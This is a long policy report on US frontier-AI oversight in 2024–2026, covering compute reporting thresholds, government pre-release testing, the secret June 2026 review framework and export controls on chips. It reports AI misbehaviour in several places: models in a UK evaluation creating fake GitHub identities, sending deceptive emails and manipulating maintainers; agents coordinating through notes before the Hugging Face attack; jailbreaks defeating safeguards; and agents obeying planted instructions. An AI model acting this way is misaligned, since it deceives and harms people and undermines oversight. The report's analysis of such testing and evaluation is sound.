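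Outsiders rarely know a closed model's parameter count or how much data it was trained on, so they often estimate its training compute from the number of chips and the length of training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the US threshold and twice the EU's. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^26, about four times the US threshold. The US threshold was evidently meant for the next generation of models. Commerce acknowledged in its proposal that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it estimated that between zero and 15 companies met either the model or the cluster threshold.

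### Is compute a good test?

The main objection is that compute measures what went into a model, while governments care about what the model can do. DeepSeek's R1 nearly matched its best American rivals, yet training its base model, V3, took only about 3% of the threshold. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. As a Chinese company, DeepSeek would probably have been exempt anyway, but an American developer using the same methods would not have had to report either.

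Developers can also improve a model without adding to its training compute, by giving it software tools or letting it work longer on each question. If they train a small model on a larger one's answers, the small model's training total may leave out most of the computing behind its abilities. Commerce's draft counted fine-tuning as training but left unclear whether a company should add up separate rounds of training on the same model.

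The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. Developers know their compute budget before there is a model to test, so a reporting rule can use it to cover planned training. Officials can also roughly check the figure against chip purchases and electricity use, and it does not depend on a company's opinion of its own model.

A compute threshold works reasonably well for a duty that only requires a report, because the developer of a large but harmless model has only filled in some forms. The more serious error is missing a dangerous model below the threshold, which becomes more likely each year as training methods improve. Regular updates could have helped by lowering the threshold, but Commerce seemed to intend the opposite, since it suggested that updates might limit the number of additional companies that had to report.

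Some later proposals add a financial test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. This would spare small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt any that had an unusually capable model.

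### The survey and the proposed rule

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the reporting duty. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was also considering legislation and working with other countries on rules.

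Biden had ordered that the government receive information continuously, which a single survey did not achieve. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system. According to its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the system would cover development, cybersecurity and red-teaming results.

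Each quarter, a company above a threshold would have sent an email listing the large training runs and cluster purchases it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

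Besides the three subjects in Biden's order, the bureau wanted "other information" on safety, reliability and national security risks. The proposal describes this fourth subject as something the order required, but section 4.2 of the order does not include it. The Defense Production Act is probably broad enough to allow the question anyway.

Developers' answers would have stayed confidential unless the president decided that secrecy was contrary to national defence, unlike the public reports that companies promised in 2023. Officials would have seen how a developer protected its model weights, but researchers such as Wang and colleagues would still have had to rely on what companies chose to publish.

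Commerce took comments until 11 October 2024 and never issued a final rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the text as a proposal that November. By then, Trump had won the election after promising to repeal the order on which the proposal was based.

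### Why Trump ended the duty

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It credits America's lead to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and says that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy.

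The White House argued that Biden's requirements were needlessly burdensome and would hold back private innovation, but this is not a very convincing objection to the reporting duty. Commerce expected quarterly reporting to take a combined 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which include some of the richest in the world. If 15 companies had to report, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one employee's time.

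A better argument against the duty was that reports on the location of every large cluster and the protection of every leading model's weights would have been an attractive target for foreign spies. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. Opponents could also reasonably fear that the reporting duty would turn into a requirement to get permission, although section 4.2 did not let Commerce stop a training run.

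Trump's second order also called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. It covered innovation, infrastructure and international policy, and under it agencies were to find and remove rules that hindered AI. The plan did not bring back compulsory reports, but it kept Biden's aim of learning about dangerous capabilities. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was to work with developers on evaluating frontier models for national security risks, though developers could refuse to help.

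### What the government lost

Advance notice was probably the most useful thing the government gave up. Under the proposed rule, companies would have told officials about a very large training run up to six months before it began, while pre-release testing starts only when a model exists. The government also lost a right to ask how companies protected their model weights, about which they publish little, and a right to see unfavourable red-team results.

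Information about computing clusters was easier to replace. Large data centres need planning permission and a lot of electricity, and Epoch AI tracks many of them from public sources. The Commerce Department also kept the answers to its 2024 survey, though these would have gone out of date within about a year.

Officials never published the results, so it is hard to say how much they had learned. For instance, xAI trained most of Grok-3 while the order was in force, but whether it reported the run is not public. The duty might not have helped much with the agent incidents of 2026, because Section 4.2 covered the results of red-team tests but did not require companies to report accidents during them. The bureau would have had to ask about accidents under its broader fourth question.

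### The position in December 2026

No federal statute, rule or executive order in force in December 2026 requires developers in general to report large training runs. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that the United States still has no single comprehensive AI law. The review under the June 2026 order does not require preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Companies may have agreed to give notice of training under the order's unpublished framework, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that even which models it covers is unclear.

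Trump's Super Intelligence Force has come closest to announcing a new reporting duty, though for incidents rather than training runs. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying a report by Axios, says the Force called incident reporting a national security duty and not a voluntary step, although the Force cannot make binding rules. Some states have their own reporting laws, but these do not entitle federal officials to the information that Biden's order covered.

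Several proposals would restore part of the lost reporting duties. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would make large Pentagon AI suppliers report how they protect model weights and confirm the information at least every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development if there is "an imminent catastrophic risk", a power that Biden's order did not grant.

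Newer proposals also cover the use of AI to develop AI, which compute thresholds do not measure. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. If AI speeds up research, a company could make large gains in capability without a training run big enough that the 2023 thresholds would have required a report.

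A president could bring back the old reports without waiting for these bills to pass. Trump revoked Biden's instruction to Commerce, but that instruction relied on a power in the Defense Production Act that only Congress can take away. As long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the Act, Commerce could send developers another compulsory survey.

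## Government testing of models before release

In pre-release testing, a developer gives government evaluators access to a model before the public so that the evaluators can measure what harm it could do. Since the duty to report large training runs ended, this testing has been the US government's main way of learning about unreleased models. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced institutes to do this testing in November 2023. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither institute can forbid a release. In June 2026 President Trump added a more secretive review in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the central role. Critics say this review amounts to a licensing requirement.

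### How a test works

A test starts with an agreement between the developer and the institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after their release. One of the earliest tests, that autumn, was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a wiki entry from EA Crux Project, describes this test as the first joint evaluation by the American and British governments.

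Evaluators often test a different version of the model from the one customers will get. A finished chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it mostly shows how well it refuses. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators can test the safeguards separately by trying to trick the protected version into answering. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases.

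The main subjects are these:

- **Cyber.** The model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems, which range from single puzzles to simulated company networks.
- **Biology.** The model answers questions and plans laboratory work, and specialists judge whether its help would make a dangerous project easier.
- **Loss of control.** Evaluators look for signs that the model would hide what it is doing, copy itself or use methods that its user did not allow.

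Loss of control is the hardest of the three to test, because a model can reach the right answer by unacceptable means. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators have to read every step. He told the Associated Press that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

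The developer sees the findings and can fix the problems. Officials from other US agencies may see them too, since experts from across government can join CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees only what the institute or the developer publishes. The US and UK institutes published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

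A bad test result has no automatic consequence, so the government would need another legal power to stop a developer from releasing the model anyway. Tests can still make products safer when the developer cooperates. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, though the product had been on sale since July.

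### From safety to security

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

The American change came in June and was more openly political. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted companies to have somewhere to check that a model was safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

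The current remit, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, emphasizes "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Staff also assess foreign models for hidden backdoors and malign influence, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology. Loss of control is not named, although the words "such as" leave room for it.

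Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's core work as largely unchanged. That seems right for the tests, but the same small office now has to both test American companies' models and defend those companies against foreign regulators.

The centre got its third name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026 to match Trump's new term for AI. It had also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job in April after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

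Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection might bring more money. The centre needs more because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The claim about publishing is slightly too broad, because NIST has announced guidance from the centre, under its new name, on handling incidents during training and evaluation. That guidance advises developers and includes no results for particular models.

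### Testing agreements and Chinese models

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but its list of five includes Microsoft and omits Meta.

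The Action Plan had directed CAISI to work with developers on such tests ten months before the agreements. The agreements were therefore a less sharp change from the administration's earlier approach than Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) claimed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, probably made both sides move faster.

CAISI can test most Chinese models without an agreement because their developers publish the weights. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

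These evaluations come too late to prevent a release, but they can help a company or an agency decide whether to use the model. The centre also has the job of promoting American AI, which gives it a reason to make Chinese models look bad. A specific, repeatable measurement is easier to trust than the centre's general conclusions about who is ahead.

### Two British tests in 2026

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test could not show how the model would perform against an alert security team.

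In the second case, the July evaluation with real internet access, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate real people who maintain software on the site. GitHub confirmed that this broke its rules.

The institute's researchers do not fully understand why the models turned from the test environment to real targets. Mythos 5 took most of the actions, but these came from a few connected behaviours, so they are poor evidence that it is the more dangerous model. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring. A sealed simulation would have protected the people on GitHub, but it might also have hidden the behaviour.

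### How the June 2026 order came about

In May 2026, White House officials argued over how much power the government should have over new AI models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, described two options, a formal government review of new models and an arrangement giving officials first access to a model but no power to block it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also considering a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments.

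Lennett recalls that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". The comparison alarmed people who opposed licensing, because the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. The May draft explicitly ruled out such a system.

On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the plans, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. The Washington lobbying firm BGR wrote in a note that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Trump said he did not want to slow innovation.

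He signed a revised version in private on 2 June. BGR found two notable changes from the draft. The final order cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because little else changed. He has a point, since the government still sets the threshold and helps choose who gets early access. But two months is a long time for a company whose rivals may release a better model in the meantime.

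### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. These determine when a model becomes a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
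3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the model from theft, leaks and misuse.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" for early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A model could therefore spend a month with the government and then more time with a small group of partners, and the order sets no limit on that second period.

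The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The table compares the three kinds of testing.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | Review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Cyber, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Cyber, biology, chemistry, foreign models | Cyber |
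| Who leads it | Technical staff in a science ministry | Technical staff at NIST | The NSA director decides what is covered |
| What the public learns | Some results | Some results, though fewer in 2026 | Nothing unless someone chooses to disclose it |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None under the order |

Keeping the benchmarks secret makes some sense. If the tests were published, a hostile government could learn which capabilities worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score well. But the order lets the agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

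Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director should not both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She proposes that government-funded research centres check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which it could do without revealing anything about the benchmarks.

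### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to turn this outline into a framework that companies could use, and the White House said they had met the deadline. On 4 August it briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials planned a public event to promote the framework but would not publish it.

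Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were present when it was discussed or who heard about it afterwards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them after release.

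"National security risks" sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the order, but without the text it is unclear whether officials meant to widen the review. Several offices will conduct the review instead of a single agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to launch, not early versions. Testing these later versions would show more accurately what the public will get, but it would leave less time to fix a serious problem.

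One reported provision would limit employees' access to a model during the 30 days, keep the model in a high-security environment, and log everyone who used it. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If so, it would cover the company's internal use of unreleased models, which most earlier proposals did not. But Axios does not specify whose employees it means, and the provision could just as well describe precautions for government employees.

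Accounts also differ on how much the companies knew in advance. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details. Axios' *Scoop* of 9 September 2026 says industry had received a draft and sent back changes. Both could be true if the companies saw an early version but not the final one, or if different companies saw different things.

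The September article also reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies were relying on memory. The final copy contained no process for reporting incidents publicly. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as officials telling companies "you know what I mean". That definition may work for OpenAI, whose newest model clearly qualifies, but a company slightly behind the leaders could reasonably be unsure whether its model does.

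The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a great deal to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for early access to nearly all the models it most wants to test.

### The models that officials reviewed

In June 2026, before the framework existed, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it offered a limited preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media.

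On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, treats that report as the start of government approval for public releases. The delay lasted only 12 days, but nobody has published what officials learned in that time or why they were satisfied.

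GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case since the framework took effect. Altman confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed it before release. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, which cites Axios, he said the process was not mandatory, "But we of course did it." He called the review productive. Outsiders cannot check that description because, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place.

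OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had security concerns. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The article doesn't suggest that a government test led to the decision.

### Is the review a licence in practice?

A licensing system forbids people to do something without permission and punishes those who do it anyway. The June order does neither, and its clause against mandatory licensing also rules out any "preclearance, or permitting requirement".

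This clause limits what officials can do under that section of the order, but not what they can do under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This did not legally contradict the order, because export controls rest on a separate statute, although the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. The forced withdrawal also gave every other developer a good reason to agree to government requests.

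OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 came two weeks later and is the best evidence for the licensing claim. The company changed a plan it plainly preferred and waited for officials before going further. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir adds two reasons companies may feel unable to stay out. The benchmarks are classified, so a developer has to talk to the government to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, so taking part could help a developer win important customers.

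Still, the evidence is thin. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with officials for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's treatment. Under a licensing system, companies would normally know whether to apply, but Semafor reported a concern that firms outside the 4 August briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

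The claim is therefore fairly convincing for the few companies with the most capable closed models, and wrong for nearly everyone else. Those few may be worse off than under an open licensing law, which would normally have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress and *Lawfare* articles, says officials could abuse the secrecy. For example, they could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never know. He offers no evidence that anyone has tried this.

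Conner wants the government to keep the power to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to grant it for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. That would also be better for developers, who could challenge a decision they thought was political.

### Is it too weak?

Other critics think the review does too little to protect the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Without seeing the rulebook, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it or whether it is any good.

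The exclusion of open-weight models is a larger weakness, since a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Including them could have brought in American open-weight developers, some of whom are unsure whether they may submit a model at all. It would not have brought in the Chinese developers, though. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that.

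Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face attack to early May, when agents working on security tasks began leaving notes for one another. To catch this, officials would have needed access during development, or at least a prompt report when the agents first misbehaved.

The Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. These would partly fill this gap. Officials would learn of failures that a month of testing might miss, and even developers that had not volunteered for a review would have to send reports. But someone in government would have to investigate them, and CAISI's $10 million a year would not pay for many investigators.

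## Export controls on chips, model weights and released models

An export control forbids people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a licence. Wilfully breaking one is a crime, whereas the pre-release reviews of 2026 are officially voluntary. The US government has applied export controls to the chips that train frontier models, to the model weights that training produces and, for 18 days in June 2026, to the use of two finished models. Its legal authority clearly covers chips, but it is much less clear whether that authority covers people typing questions into a chatbot.

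### How export-control law works

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the president control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, mostly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's Export Administration Regulations deal mainly with civilian products that also have military uses. Someone who wilfully violates the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties are far heavier than the $10,000 fine for violating Biden's reporting requirement.

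A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to the bureau for a licence, naming the item, the buyer and the destination. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. The regulations set how strictly officials should judge it. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse nearly every application, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

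The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A buyer in Malaysia may need a second licence to sell a controlled chip to a company in China, or even to another company in Malaysia. The controls also cover some foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used American technology or equipment. This matters for AI because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's best chips.

If a company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, US law also treats this as an export to that person's home country and calls it a "deemed export". The rule would cover an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, but not one with permanent residency.

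The bureau normally changes its rules in public, but it can send one company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a specific export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop particular chip sales to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. The bureau can therefore issue a letter very quickly, but few people check the reasoning before it takes effect.

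### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The US chip controls began on 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced military systems, speed up its military planning and commit human rights abuses. The controls were also bound to hurt Chinese AI companies, because chips that train chatbots can also be used for weapons research, and American officials cannot monitor what buyers do with them. Later rules targeted AI more openly. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) describes the December 2024 rules, which added controls on high-speed memory, as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI.

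The bureau rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes, and developers have trained many models with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 teraflops), so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the threshold of 4,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from getting a lower rating by quoting the chip's speed at a different bit length. The H100, for instance, handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is the same either way.

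| Nvidia chip | 16-bit teraflops | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Slightly above |
| H100, H800 and H200 | About 989 | About 15,800 | More than three times as high |
| H20 | 148 | About 2,370 | About half |

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, a speed that matters when thousands of chips train one model together. Nvidia reduced the connection speed of the A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which could calculate as fast as the originals.

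In October 2023 the bureau removed the connection test, which brought both chips under control. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) reports that the bureau presented the revision as closing loopholes. The revision also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips that together matched the performance of a banned one.

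Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The revised rule's lower tier started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips as dense as the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370. That is only 15% of the H100's TPP, but TPP doesn't account for memory. A computer running a finished model has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer, so memory speed often determines how fast the answer appears. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which made the H20 quite good for running a frontier model, though it was poor for training one.

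### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result. The administration reversed this decision in July. Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share.

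The following month, the bureau put this decision into a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the rule moved applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It limits sales of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to users in the United States. Sellers must also show that the sales will not cause shortages at home, and buyers must keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

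In nine months the administration had gone from restricting the H20 to considering sales of a chip with nearly seven times its TPP. There is a serious argument for selling. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that American technology companies need revenue from China to develop their next products, although the sales help China catch up. It also warns that strict controls encourage customers to find other suppliers and encourage other countries to create them. This argument is weaker for a chip that Chinese companies cannot nearly match, and the H200 was well ahead of most Chinese chips when Trump approved its sale.

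### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence for the chips, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). This requirement did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres that others owned.

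The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. If a data centre does not provide enough information about its customers, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

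The limit would stop a Chinese company from training the largest models this way, but not from doing useful work. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations and a little over four months to repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3.

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, if the exporter reports them. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of resale to forbidden buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if their suppliers send monthly reports.

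Lawyers doubt whether the bureau has the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, since the customer receives no chip, software or technology. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The November rule avoids this problem by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips. That is a stretch, though the rule still controls a physical product that the law plainly covers.

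### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

DeepSeek's R1, which people usually cite as evidence that the controls failed, shows that the first rule had a large loophole and that DeepSeek used its chips very efficiently. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until the 2023 revision. R1 is much weaker evidence about the revised rule, which could take years to have its full effect because Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought.

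DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of American export controls. Chinese companies were also willing to rent chips abroad despite the extra cost and legal risk, which suggests that they could not get enough good ones at home.

The gap between the two countries' models has nevertheless stayed small. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. Nobody can observe how far behind they would have been with unlimited chips, so the controls may have prevented China from catching up or may have made little difference. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

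Enforcement has also been patchy. Smugglers have moved restricted chips through third countries. S&P Global, citing CSIS, reports that by July 2026 the bureau had added no companies to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Meanwhile, the bureau was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

The controls have probably made frontier training slower and more expensive in China and limited how many customers Chinese developers can serve, but they have not kept those developers far from the frontier. Public evidence is not enough to judge whether the controls have held back the Chinese military, which was their main aim in 2022.

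### The control on model weights

Export controls on chips limit who can train a powerful model, but they don't stop someone from copying a finished model to a computer abroad. The Biden administration tried to cover both chips and finished models in its AI Diffusion rule, released on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that the Commerce Department wanted to keep the technology from people who might use it for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance, while sharing its benefits with partner countries.

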